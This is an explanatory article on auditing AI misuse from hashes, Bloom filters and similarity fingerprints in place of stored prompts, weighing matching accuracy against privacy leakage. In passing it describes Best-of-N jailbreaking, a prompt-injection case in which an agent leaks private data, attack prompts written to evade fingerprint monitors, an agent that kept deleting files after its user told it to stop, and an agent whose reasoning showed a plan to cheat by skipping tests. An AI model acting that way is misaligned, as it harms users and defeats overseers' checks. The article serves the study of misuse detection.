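# Auditing AI Misuse from Encoded Logs Instead of Stored Conversations

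## What providers keep, what investigators ask, and how digests are made

Many companies that run AI models keep, for a while, the prompts users send and the outputs the model returns. They do this partly so that staff can investigate abuse, such as someone using the model to write malware or an automated agent that went on deleting files after its user told it to stop. Auditing from encoded logs would mean doing some of that work from digests. A digest is an encoded record, such as a short code, a row of bits or a list of numbers, that software computes from the text and the company keeps in its place. The company could then delete the conversation and still, in principle, check certain things about it.

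A digest helps an investigator only if it preserves some information about the conversation, and that information is also available to anyone else who obtains the digest. Other fields faced this trade-off first. Medical researchers have long linked patient records through encoded names, and network engineers have proposed storing digests of internet traffic. Much of the evidence comes from these fields because AI providers have published little of their own.

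### The dispute over 30 days of logs

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API, which businesses use to connect their software to its models, and keeps these abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. The logs may hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the output of classifiers (automated filters that label text as suspicious). OpenAI keeps them longer where the law requires it, or where it considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. A customer can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI commits not to store prompts and outputs after the model has processed a request. OpenAI has to approve the application, and the customer takes responsibility for its users' conduct. Even under ZDR, if a filter flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review.

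Customers who want ZDR tend to be organisations with confidential information they aren't free to share. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research, and acknowledges that for many organisations a retention requirement conflicts with their security obligations or with commitments to the people they serve. Keeping a copy on the provider's servers gives thieves another copy to steal and courts another to demand, however careful the provider is.

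Providers also retain data to detect misuse. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that otherwise have ZDR, though some can keep ZDR under an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. An espionage or extortion campaign may be even harder to spot because no single request has to look alarming.

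OpenAI describes the same problem. Its August 2026 announcement mentions people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that look like ordinary research individually but like a cyberattack when read together. The companies differ over who should hold the text in the meantime, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) points out. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI leaves the text on the customer's infrastructure or stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls, and its own staff receive only a safety signal, a short alert giving the kind and severity of the suspected misuse. Neither company has replaced the text with a digest, so under both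 arrangements somebody still stores the conversation, at least for a while.

### What an investigation has to find out

Whether digests could take over depends on what an investigator would want from the stored text. Five questions cover most of it:

- Has this exact text appeared before? A security firm publishes a malicious prompt, and the provider wants to know whether any of its users sent it.
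- Who else sent something like it, perhaps reworded or in another language?
- What did one account do over a week or a month?
- What did the model say in reply, and, if it was working as an agent, what commands did it run and which files or websites did it touch?
- Why did it do that?

Digests suit investigators who already have a text and want to know whether it has appeared before or who sent something similar. Following an account over time mostly takes metadata, such as a stable account number, times and volumes. In *How do you log LLM API calls without storing user prompts?*, a discussion on a forum for AI developers, one developer's sample log entry records the model, the response time, 812 input tokens (word fragments), 244 output tokens, and a 16-character hash in place of the prompt. A month of such entries could show an account's traffic tripling overnight or the same prompt recurring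 fifty times. The developer had already found, though, that the hash helps to identify repeated failures but does little to explain why the model behaved badly.

That limit is severe when a model acts on its own. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation accident investigation to trace an agent's failure along a chain of causes. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and sends a user's private data to a stranger. In their scheme, poor filtering of the agent's inputs would be a system factor, the hostile page a contextual factor, and the agent's misreading of the situation a cognitive error. Each cause needs a different fix, and to tell them apart an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used.

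The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, is among the most useful of these records. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes the general point that intent often appears there before it shows in the agent's actions. A hash of that reasoning could later confirm that a transcript is genuine, but an investigator who did not already have the transcript could learn nothing about the plan from the hash.

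### From exact hashes to embeddings

An exact hash is a fixed-length code that a mathematical function computes from a text. SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Cryptographic hash functions are designed so that changing one input bit flips about half of the output bits, so the codes don't reveal that the two inputs differ by only one letter. A log of exact hashes can therefore show whether a given text has appeared, but it can't match a version that differs by even a comma. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many variations of the same prompt, would appear in such a log as hundreds of unrelated codes.

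There is no practical way to reverse a good hash function, but someone with a stolen log of exact hashes can still test a guess by hashing it ("write a resignation letter") and looking for the result in the log. Someone replying in the developers' forum warns against storing plain prompt hashes by default for this reason, and adds that the same prompt always gets the same hash, which links separate requests.

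A keyed hash prevents outsiders from guessing the text because its code depends on a secret key as well as on the text. Only someone with the key can compute the code or test a guess against it. If two companies hash "hello" under different keys, they get unrelated codes, and an outsider who has neither key cannot tell whether either code stands for "hello". The standard method is called HMAC. Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher (2009), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters*, describe its use in medical research. Two institutions agree on a key, hash their patients' names and send only the codes to a third party, who finds the matches without learning the names. Matching records about the same person across databases is called record linkage, and doing it on encoded data makes it privacy-preserving. But a keyed hash, like an unkeyed one, gives a different code when the text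 changes even slightly, so a name that a hospital clerk has misspelled will not match the correct spelling.

Schnell and colleagues handled misspellings with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that are all initially 0. Each piece of a text sets a few bits to 1, at positions given by hash functions. The pieces are usually q-grams, which are runs of q consecutive characters, called bigrams when q is 2. As an example, Schnell and colleagues compare two spellings of a surname, adding a blank at each end so that the first and last letters count too.

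| Name | Bigrams (`_` marks a blank) | Bits on, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| smith | `_s` `sm` `mi` `it` `th` `h_` | 11 |
| smyth | `_s` `sm` `my` `yt` `th` `h_` | 10 |

The two names have six bigrams each and share four. Dice similarity, a common score for such overlap, is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is 2 × 4 / 12, or 0.67.

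Two hash functions then encode each name's bigrams in a filter. The bigram `_s` switches on positions 1 and 5 in both filters because both use the same functions. The bigram `it` occurs only in "smith" and switches on 27 and 29, while `yt` occurs only in "smyth" and switches on 2 and 3. Once all the bigrams are encoded, the filters have 11 and 10 positions switched on, with 8 in common, which gives a similarity score of 2 × 8 / (11 + 10), or 0.76. This is close to the true figure but slightly higher. Six bigrams and two functions should switch on 12 positions per name, but some bigrams landed on positions that were already on, which lowered the totals and raised the score. Anyone holding the two filters can compute this score without the names, bigrams or key, as long as both parties encoded in the same way.

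A Bloom filter can also record which pieces of text have appeared before. A provider can add the pieces of many texts to one large filter and later check whether all the positions for a new piece are on. If any position is off, the piece was never added. If all are on, it probably was, though other pieces may have switched on those positions by chance.

Prompts are much longer than surnames, and the alphabet allows only 676 pairs of letters, so two long, unrelated prompts will share a large part of their bigrams. Longer pieces are more distinctive. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) uses runs of 25 characters to find copied passages in a model's output. But with runs this long, a single altered character can stop up to 25 overlapping pieces from matching.

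Letter-matching fails when a text is reworded. "I lost my bank card" and "My debit card has gone missing" mean much the same but share few runs of letters. An embedding handles such pairs better. It is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A toy model with four numbers might produce (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6) for the first sentence and (0.7, −0.2, −0.1, −0.5) for the second. However, embeddings retain much of the original text's information, and researchers have reconstructed text from them.

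A fingerprint is a short digest built so that similar texts get similar codes. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), a Microsoft design for sharing warnings about prompt attacks, makes fingerprints from embeddings. It first replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders, then computes the embedding and replaces each number in it with 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. This shrinks each entry from 32 bits to one. The number of positions at which two fingerprints differ measures the distance between them. The toy lists above become 1010 and 1000, which differ in one position.

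Other fingerprints start from the raw characters or bytes and ignore meaning. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), guidance for the US standards agency NIST, treats "fingerprint" as another name for a similarity digest. Comparing exact hashes gives a yes or no, whereas comparing similarity digests gives a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. The guidance also separates resemblance, where two texts of similar size are alike, from containment, where a short text sits inside a long one. An investigator would need both, because a malicious instruction may arrive on its own or in the middle of a fifty-page document. A similarity score cannot settle what the sender wanted because, as the guidance cautions, malicious material can look very much like innocent material. Its example is a remote-login program with a hidden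 back door, which closely matches the honest version.

### Measuring matches and adding noise

Three measures recur in this literature. Recall is the share of real cases that a method finds, precision is the share of its flags that are real cases, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. When real cases are rare, a method can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have low precision. For example, suppose ten of a provider's million accounts sent a certain attack prompt, and a digest test flags nine of them along with one in every thousand innocent accounts. Recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, but precision is below 1% because the test also flags about 1,000 innocent accounts. An investigator without the conversations has no easy way to tell which flags are real.

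The main formal tool for privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on one person's data. Randomised response is one way to achieve it. The software flips each reported bit with a known probability, so each person can plausibly deny their own answer. If 60% of a large group would truthfully report a 1 and the software flips each bit with a probability of 25%, about 55% of the reported bits will be 1s. An analyst who knows the flipping rate can work back from that to 60%.

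BinaryShield flips the bits of its fingerprints in this way before they leave the service that made them. It keeps each bit with probability e^α / (e^α + 1), where α is an adjustable parameter. When α is 0, that probability is one half and the fingerprint is pure noise. When α is 1, it is about 73%, and a reported 1 is e (about 2.7) times as likely if the true bit was 1 as if it was 0. This limit applies to each bit separately, so someone trying to tell which of two candidate prompts produced a fingerprint can combine the evidence from every position where their fingerprints differ. Differential privacy for logs more generally is at an early stage. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident record of how companies build and run their models, leaves differential privacy for sensitive logs to future research.

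### Who might get hold of a digest

A log of digests has to be safe from a thief who copies it, an employee who holds the key, and a court or agency that demands it. A safeguard against one may not work against another.

A thief who has the log and plenty of time, but no key, can reverse exact hashes by guessing wherever the texts are predictable. Keyed hashes resist guessing, but equal texts still produce equal codes, so the thief can see which codes are common. In record linkage, this has been enough to do damage. Rohde, Christen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure*, note that an attacker can match the most common Bloom filter in a database to the most common surname. The attacker's access to population statistics somewhat weakens the 2009 argument by Schnell and colleagues that nobody could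 reconstruct the names from the filters alone. It is unclear how far this applies to prompts, because people's own sentences rarely repeat, while a business may send the same template thousands of times a day.

A keyed hash is no better than a plain one against an employee who has the key, because the employee can test any guess. Record linkage avoids this problem because the hospitals keep the key and the unit that compares the codes never sees it. An AI provider that hashes its own traffic handles the unencrypted text when the model reads it, and would also hold both the log and the key unless the customer kept the key. If the company holds the key, it can only supervise access to it. Anthropic allows only a small set of approved reviewers to access the conversations it retains, and records every access in a log that they cannot alter. A company could guard a key in the same way, but this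 would only make abuse traceable.

A court can order the company to produce both the log and the key, so keeping the key secret doesn't protect users from such an order. The type of digest limits what the company can hand over. If the log holds keyed hashes and no text, an agency that already has a particular message could check whether an account sent it, but could learn little by browsing. An agency given embeddings might recover a good part of what the person wrote.

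### Existing systems

As of December 2026, no AI provider appears to have published a system that audits its users' traffic from Bloom-encoded digests. The software in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* does use a Bloom filter with a language model, but it encodes copyrighted works rather than users' text and checks the model's output against them.

BinaryShield comes closest among designs from a provider. When one Microsoft service detects an attack prompt, it would send the prompt's fingerprint to sister services that privacy rules bar from seeing the prompt itself. Each of them would fingerprint its own past traffic the same way and look for similar fingerprints. The design does not use Bloom filters, and it assumes that every service still has a history to search, so the fingerprint replaces the text only in transit between services.

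The nearest match to the whole idea is in network forensics, the investigation of crimes committed over computer networks. A payload attribution system stores Bloom filters of the data that crossed a network and discards the data. Investigators can later give it an excerpt, such as a piece of a computer worm or a leaked document, and it checks whether the excerpt crossed the network in a certain period and then which sender and receiver it passed between. To identify the sender and receiver, the system tries the excerpt with every pair on record, since the filter also encodes each piece of data joined to the identities of its sender and receiver. Hosseini and Jahangir (2019), in *An Effective Payload Attribution Scheme for Cybercriminal Detection*, give a typical reduction of 100 to 1, from 4 gigabytes of traffic to a 40-megabyte filter.

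That is very close to what an AI provider would want, but Hosseini and Jahangir report that nobody had put these systems into practice, which they blame on false positives. Earlier researchers found low error rates, but they had tested only whether the filters could detect that an excerpt had appeared. When Hosseini and Jahangir also tested the search for the sender, the older designs flagged many innocent pairs, because each additional pair tried is another chance for a false match. They significantly reduce false matches by leaving the shortest and least distinctive pieces out of the filter and narrowing down the candidate pairs before trying them. These changes don't help an investigator check the false matches that remain, because the traffic is gone.

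## What the mathematics says about matching and leakage

The way Bloom filters fill up partly explains the false matches that Hosseini and Jahangir found in network logs. As software adds items to a filter, it turns on more positions, so an unrelated item is more likely to have all its positions already on. Prompts fill a filter much faster than surnames do.

### How quickly a filter fills

Adding n items to a filter of m bits with k hash functions involves kn picks of a bit position. Each pick misses a particular bit with probability 1 − 1/m, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very nearly e^(−kn/m). The share of bits turned on is therefore about 1 − e^(−kn/m).

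In a filter of 1,000 bits with 30 hash functions, a name of six bigrams makes 180 picks, which turn on about 16% of the bits (1 − e^(−0.18)). That leaves enough bits off for different names to produce different patterns. A 400-word prompt has perhaps 350 distinct bigrams, which make 10,500 picks and turn on 99.997% of the bits, leaving an average of 0.03 bits off. Nearly every prompt of that length would therefore produce the same 1,000 ones, whether the user wanted a recipe or a phishing email.

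A filter works best for distinguishing texts when it is about half full. For the same prompt and 30 hash functions, that takes about 15,000 bits, or 1.9 kilobytes. The prompt is about 2.4 kilobytes, and a compressed copy would probably be smaller than the filter.

Using fewer hash functions avoids the crowding but makes the filter easier to decode. With one function, the 350 bigrams fill only 30% of the 1,000 bits. But there are only 729 possible pairs of letters and blanks, so each filled bit stands for one pair or a few. Anyone who can compute the function can therefore recover something close to a plain list of the letter pairs in the prompt.

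Filling also inflates similarity scores. If two unrelated texts each switch on a share f of the bits, they will by chance share about f² of all positions, so their Dice similarity will be about f instead of near 0. Unrelated names score about 0.16 when their filters are 16% full, and unrelated texts score about 0.5 when their filters are half full. In *Options for encoding names for data linking*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2018) compared 384,370 Australian surnames with one another, using 100-bit filters and three hash functions. The filters overstated the similarity in 97% of some 147 billion comparisons, by 0.20 on average. That is about what the formula gives for a seven-letter surname, whose eight bigrams fill 21% of such a filter. In one of the worst cases, "runt" and "meij", which share no bigrams, scored 0.74.

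Some errors come from the bigrams and would remain in a filter of any size. "Takata", "takataka" and "tataka" contain the same set of letter pairs, so they get identical filters. The set doesn't record the order of the pairs or how often each occurs, so it loses much of a prompt's structure.

### Checking whether a passage has appeared

A provider that only wants to know whether a passage has appeared before can use one large filter and test for membership. Suppose the filter has m bits and holds n passages, each hashed to k positions. A passage that nobody added produces a false match if all k of its positions are on, which has a probability of about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. Each test depends on very few bits if there are too few hash functions, and the filter fills up if there are too many. False matches are least likely when k = (m/n) × ln 2, which leaves about half the bits on. *LoPub* (2016),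 a scheme for publishing data collected from many people, gives the filter length needed at that k as m = n × ln(1/p) / (ln 2)², where p is the false match rate that the designer will accept.

A Bloom filter with a 1% false-positive rate requires about 9.6 bits per item and seven hash functions. Each tenfold cut in that rate adds 4.8 bits per item. Item length doesn't affect the size, so a filter for a million whole prompts would take up 1.2 megabytes.

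A filter built from whole prompts can match only whole prompts. To match excerpts, the provider has to add pieces of each prompt, and a prompt of 2,400 characters contains 2,376 overlapping runs of 25 characters. Adding all of them takes roughly 9.6 bits per character of text, more than the 8 bits needed to store the character itself. Adding non-overlapping blocks of 100 characters instead takes about an eightieth of the space of the text, but the filter then misses any excerpt that does not contain a complete, unaltered block.

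To find out who sent a passage, the provider also needs a separate filter for each account. If it tests a one-block passage against a million accounts at a 1% false-positive rate, about 10,000 accounts that never sent it will match. If the passage has three blocks and all of them must match, that number falls to about one. Membership tests can therefore work well for long verbatim passages, but much less well for short or edited ones.

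### Ten real cases in a million conversations

The arithmetic from the earlier example of ten offending accounts in a million also applies to conversations. At 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the auditor gets 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones.

Before the test, the odds that a given conversation is a real case are 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds to only 9 to 1,000. For a flag to be right half the time with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

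Published precision figures can be much higher than an operator would see in practice, because researchers often test on balanced data. Gill and colleagues used equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs. At one noise setting, BinaryShield reached a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.82, which implies that it flagged about 22% of the unrelated pairs. With ten real matches among a million pairs, the same error rates would produce more than 200,000 false flags. An operator could reduce that number by choosing a stricter threshold, but recall would fall.

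An auditor with the stored text can read the thousand flagged conversations in about two weeks, at five minutes each. An auditor with only digests needs a second test. If that test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about eight true flags and one false flag would remain. However, two tests on digests of the same text tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a novelist's scene about ransomware resembles a ransomware request in both wording and meaning. Metadata, such as a burst of new accounts that share a payment card, probably gives more independent evidence.

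Exact hashes mostly avoid this problem. The chance that two different texts have the same SHA-256 hash is negligible, so in practice every match is a copy of the text. The sender may still be a security researcher who pasted in a published attack prompt.

### Guessing the text behind a hash

That certainty also helps anyone who wants to guess what a user wrote. Australia's statistics bureau had publicly promised to turn the names in its 2016 census into hash values that nobody could reverse, and it asked Culnane and colleagues at the University of Melbourne for advice. They told the bureau that this was impossible. If the bureau can check an incoming name against a stored code, anyone who can do the same check can try every possible name until one matches. Australia has fewer than 400,000 surnames. At a seminar at the bureau, the researchers recovered a volunteer's name from its SHA-256 hash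 in a few seconds.

A hash resists guessing only if the input is one of a huge number of roughly equally likely possibilities. The modern standard is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. A long personal letter to a chatbot probably meets that standard, but a short, common question such as "Am I having a heart attack?" does not.

A long prompt can be easy to guess if most of its text is known. Suppose a clinic sends the model the same 400-word template for every patient and changes only the name. Someone who knows the template has to guess only the name. With 400,000 possible surnames and 5,000 possible first names, there are two billion combinations, which is a small number for a computer to try.

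A secret key stops outsiders from testing guesses about the original data, but the key holder can still test them. Under standard assumptions, outsiders cannot distinguish the output of HMAC from random bits. Culnane and colleagues nevertheless regard a keyed hash of names as equivalent to encryption, since in both cases whoever has the key can recover the name. An organisation can guard against a single dishonest employee by splitting the key among several people so that none of them can use it alone, but the organisation as a whole can still test guesses.

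Another option is to make the codes so short that many texts share each one. There are only 256 possible 8-bit codes, so a match no longer proves that an attacker's guess is right. But the auditor loses just as much, because a search for one attack prompt in a log of a million prompts would return about 3,900 innocent ones. Culnane and colleagues make the same point about names, where coarser codes hinder an attacker no more than they hinder the people doing authorised matching. An attacker and an auditor can also each narrow the results with other information, such as the date or the customer's location.

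### Similarity that anyone can measure

Fingerprints can be tested against approximate guesses as well as exact ones. Many use locality-sensitive hashing, in which two items are more likely to get the same code the more alike they are. SimHash, a common method, starts from a list of numbers that describes the text, such as an embedding, and treats it as an arrow in space. For each bit, the software picks a random direction and records whether the arrow points towards it or away from it. Two arrows at an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π, so on average they agree on half their bits at right angles and 90% at 18 degrees. An auditor can therefore estimate the angle by counting the matching bits.

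An attacker who has the log and can compute fingerprints can fingerprint some items of their own, estimate the distance from each one to a target in the log, and work out where the target must lie, much as a navigator fixes a position from its distances to three landmarks. *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search with Untrusted Server on Large-Scale Datasets* (Riazi, Chen and colleagues, 2016) calls this attack triangulation. It reports carrying out the attack on data with many dimensions and approximately recovering the original attributes, which were numbers. Recovering readable text from an embedding is a further step.

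They also offer a partial remedy that combines k separate hashes into each bit, so that two items with similarity R agree on a bit with probability (R^k + 1) / 2. With k = 8, items with a similarity of 0.9 agree on about 72% of their bits, while items with a similarity of 0.5 agree on 50.2%, which is hard to tell from chance. This keeps close matches detectable while obscuring the long-range distances that triangulation needs. The method's random settings must stay secret from everyone, so two servers that don't collude have to compute the codes jointly.

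Even then, someone whose guess is close to the real text will see that it is close. Riazi and colleagues accept that any method that answers similarity queries with reasonable accuracy will leak this. They also cite proofs that secure similarity search is impossible under the standard definition of secure encryption, which roughly requires that someone who sees an encrypted text cannot tell which of two candidates it contains. A code that shows which candidate is nearer cannot meet this requirement.

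Cryptographers have also tried to design digests that reveal only the answer to a single yes-or-no question. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) constructs short hashes from which one can compute whether two inputs differ in at least a chosen number of positions. The answer stays reliable even if an adversary picks the inputs after seeing the hash function. This matters for audits because someone who knows how a provider makes its fingerprints might otherwise write an attack prompt that avoids a match, or a harmless one that triggers a match. The paper also proves a lower bound on the length of such hashes, and its own hashes come close to it. But the guarantee does not cover secrecy, and anyone who can compute the hash can still test whether a guess is near the original.

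### How much noise hides

The privacy guarantee of randomised response applies to one bit at a time. At a per-bit parameter of 1, which keeps 73% of the bits, a single noisy bit can shift the odds between two candidate texts by a factor of at most e. If the candidates' fingerprints differ in d positions, the full noisy fingerprint can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^d.

This matters because an attacker may have a short list of things a user might have written. The table assumes two equally likely candidates and an attacker who picks the one that matches the noisy fingerprint in more places.

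| Positions where the candidates differ | Limit on the likelihood ratio | Attacker picks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 88% |
| 25 | 7 × 10^10 | 99.3% |
| 384 | about 10^167 | wrong less than once in 10^20 tries |

The last row represents two unrelated texts, whose 768-bit fingerprints (the length BinaryShield uses) differ in about half their positions. Noise at this level makes it much harder to reconstruct a text from scratch but gives almost no protection against someone testing a list of candidate texts.

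Enough noise to protect the whole fingerprint would make it useless. If the parameters for the 768 bits simply add up, holding their total to 1 allows each bit a parameter of 0.0013, so the software would keep each bit unchanged 50.03% of the time. According to *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017), the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits if one tolerates a tiny chance of a weaker guarantee. Ignoring constant factors, that allows a parameter of about 0.01 per bit, and the software would keep each bit unchanged 50.2% of the time. An estimate of the distance between two fingerprints would then be off by nearly 3,000 positions, although the largest possible distance is 768.

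The same thing happens with noisy Bloom filters. Google's RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from browsers, encodes a single value, such as a home page, with h hash functions and then applies randomised response. Changing the value can change at most 2h bits, so *RAPPOR* (2014) proves a total limit of 2h × ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2)), where f sets the amount of noise. With two hash functions and f = 0.5, the total is 4.4, so no report is more than 81 times as likely under one value as under another. The proof depends on the noise, because hash collisions may make two values harder to tell apart but do not provide differential privacy.

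A prompt contains hundreds of q-grams, and changing the prompt can change all of them. For filters that encode n q-grams with k hash functions, *Privacy-preserving Deep Learning based Record Linkage* (Ranbaduge, Vatsalan and Ding, 2022) flips each bit with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ε/2nk)), where ε is the total privacy limit. With 350 bigrams, 30 hash functions and a fairly loose ε of 10, the flipping probability is 49.99%. The formula allows for 21,000 changed bits, but even if it allowed only for the 1,000 bits in the filter, the probability would be 49.75%. In both cases, the resulting bits are almost random.

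Noise also removes the Bloom filter's guarantee that a negative result is correct. *DPBloomfilter* (2025) applies randomised response to filters used for membership tests. If the software leaves each bit unchanged with probability 0.73 and a test requires all seven positions to be on, only about 11% of the items in the filter will pass.

Repeated text also weakens the protection that noise provides. If a provider logs the same template fifty times with fresh noise each time, a thief who knows which entries belong together can recover about 99.9% of the bits by taking a majority vote at each position. RAPPOR avoids this by drawing the main layer of noise once for each value and reusing it. But the provider then stores identical noisy codes for identical texts, so a thief can count how often each code appears.

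One way to keep the noise small is to weaken the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (Aumüller, Bourgeat and Schmurr, 2020) protects only against changes to a few items in a set. If a is the number of items that may change and t is the smallest size of a set, the error in its similarity estimate is on the order of √(a/(tε)). Making the sets four times as large halves the error, so the method suits long texts. Applied to a prompt, it could hide whether the user mentioned one particular drug, but not that the whole conversation was about drugs.

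A cleverer way of adding noise can't do much better if the two sides distrust each other. Suppose two parties each hold a row of n bits and want to know how many positions differ, with differential privacy for both. McGregor and colleagues proved that the error must be on the order of √n, as Alabi and Khabiboulline (2026) restate in *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy*. Plain randomised response already achieves an error of this order, as *Improved Differentially Private Euclidean Distance Approximation* (2022) points out. For 768 bits, √n is about 28. Comparing an exact fingerprint with one noised at a parameter of 1 gives a typical error of 27. That is small beside the 384 positions that separate unrelated texts, so an auditor can still find close copies. The attacker in the table succeeds for the same reason, because picking between candidates takes the same calculation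 as searching for a known attack prompt.

The bound assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power. Against a realistic adversary, two parties can use cryptography to compute the distance jointly and release only a slightly noisy result, with an error that doesn't grow with n. Both parties must still hold their exact bits when they compute the distance. For an AI provider, this could mean that the customer keeps the exact fingerprints and takes part in every search.

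### Verifying a transcript

Exact hashes work very well for checking whether a transcript has been altered. Suppose the provider stores only the SHA-256 hash of each conversation, and the customer keeps the text. Months later, a dispute arises over what the model told a patient, and the customer produces a transcript. The provider hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, nobody has altered a character. If they don't, the transcript differs somewhere, but the comparison doesn't reveal where or how much. Even a change in line endings would cause a mismatch, so both sides must store the text in exactly the same form. Hashing each message separately would at least show which message had changed.

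Someone could also drop a damaging conversation entirely. A log can make this detectable by chaining its hashes, computing each one from the new record and the previous hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a small software library that does this. It can log hashes of requests and responses, and the first entry uses a fixed starting word in place of a previous hash. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start. If someone has changed or removed a record in the middle, the recomputed hashes no longer match the stored ones, and the program reports the position of the first mismatch.

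With a hash chain alone, someone could cut off the last hundred records and leave a shorter but valid chain, and someone who controls the whole log could replace it with a newly computed one. To address this, *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots that language models control, regularly signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval, the more of the recent log someone could remove unnoticed. For high-risk robots, the paper suggests doing this after every privileged action.

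These techniques are much older than language models. *AUDITA* (2026), a scheme for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, lists Merkle trees among its predecessors. A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code covers the whole log. A provider can use about 20 hashes to prove that one conversation belongs to a log of a million, while keeping the other conversations private. An internet standards draft now specifies chained records for AI agents and maps them to the logging article of the EU's AI Act.

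A chain can show that a record is missing, but not what the record contained, and it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the order of events does not establish which one caused which.

Verification can also avoid the guessing problem, because the auditor doesn't have to search the log. Each hash can cover a long random value as well as the text. If only the customer keeps that value, nobody else can test a guess until the customer hands over both the text and the value. Cryptographers call this a commitment. But the provider can then no longer search its own log for a known attack prompt, and a customer with something to hide can claim to have lost the random value.

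## How accurately encoded personal records can be matched

Health researchers have tested encoded matching on tens of millions of real records and compared the results with those of plain-text matching.

### Linking patients without exchanging names

To find out how many hospital patients die within a year of going home, a researcher has to join hospital records to death registrations. This is easy if both carry the same identity number, but otherwise the researcher needs names, birth dates and addresses, which many countries restrict access to. Statistics offices have the same problem. The UK's Office for National Statistics explored linking government records on everyone in England and Wales to support the census. It decided to handle only non-identifiable data, according to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*.

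Cancer registries in Germany were already matching hashed phonetic codes before Schnell and colleagues proposed Bloom filters in 2009. Names that sound alike get the same phonetic code, so "smith" and "smyth" still match after hashing, but so do many names that belong to different people. In 2004 Churches and Christen suggested hashing every combination of a name's bigrams. This made it possible to score how similar two names are, but it produced far more codes than there were records, and the codes for single bigrams revealed which bigrams were common. Schnell and colleagues' method needs only one Bloom filter per name.

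### The procedure

*A blinded evaluation of privacy preserving record linkage with Bloom filters* (Randall, Wichmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in Western Australia that linked 5,580,353 hospital records with 68,955 death registrations. The state health department held the plain text and encoded it. A separate team at Curtin University matched the records and received only the encoded versions.

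Before encoding any records, the data holders agree on a key and settings. In *Unlocking Potential within Health Systems Using Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, an Australian study of kidney disease, the data custodians first set an extraction template and a password. Data holders also have to clean the text before encoding it, because they can't tidy a name once it is a row of bits. In the kidney study, the health department's software removed spaces and punctuation and changed everything to lower case.

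It then made a separate 512-bit filter for each name, address and suburb, and a single keyed hash for each remaining field, such as the birth date. It used 30 hash functions per bigram for names but only 20 for addresses, because longer texts fill a filter faster. The software used only the first 20 characters of each field, which contain at most 19 bigrams. For an address, these fill about half of the filter.

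The Curtin team couldn't read any of this, but they could count how often each code occurred. Two address codes were suspiciously common, so the team guessed that they stood for entries like "Unknown" or "No Fixed Address" and removed them.

Checking every hospital record against every death registration would take about 385 billion comparisons. Linkers therefore use blocking, comparing only records that agree on a field such as a hashed birth date. Blocking saves time, but a pair that disagrees on that field is never compared.

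For each remaining pair, the software scores every field and adds up the scores. Each field's score depends on two probabilities: m, the chance that two records of the same person agree on the field, and u, the chance that two strangers' records do. Agreement adds log(m/u), and disagreement adds log((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually negative. If 95% of true pairs share a surname and 1% of strangers do, then with base-2 logarithms a shared surname adds about 6.6 and a different one subtracts about 4.3. Sharing a sex adds only about 1, because half of all strangers share it. A near match between two filters can add a score between those for agreement and disagreement.

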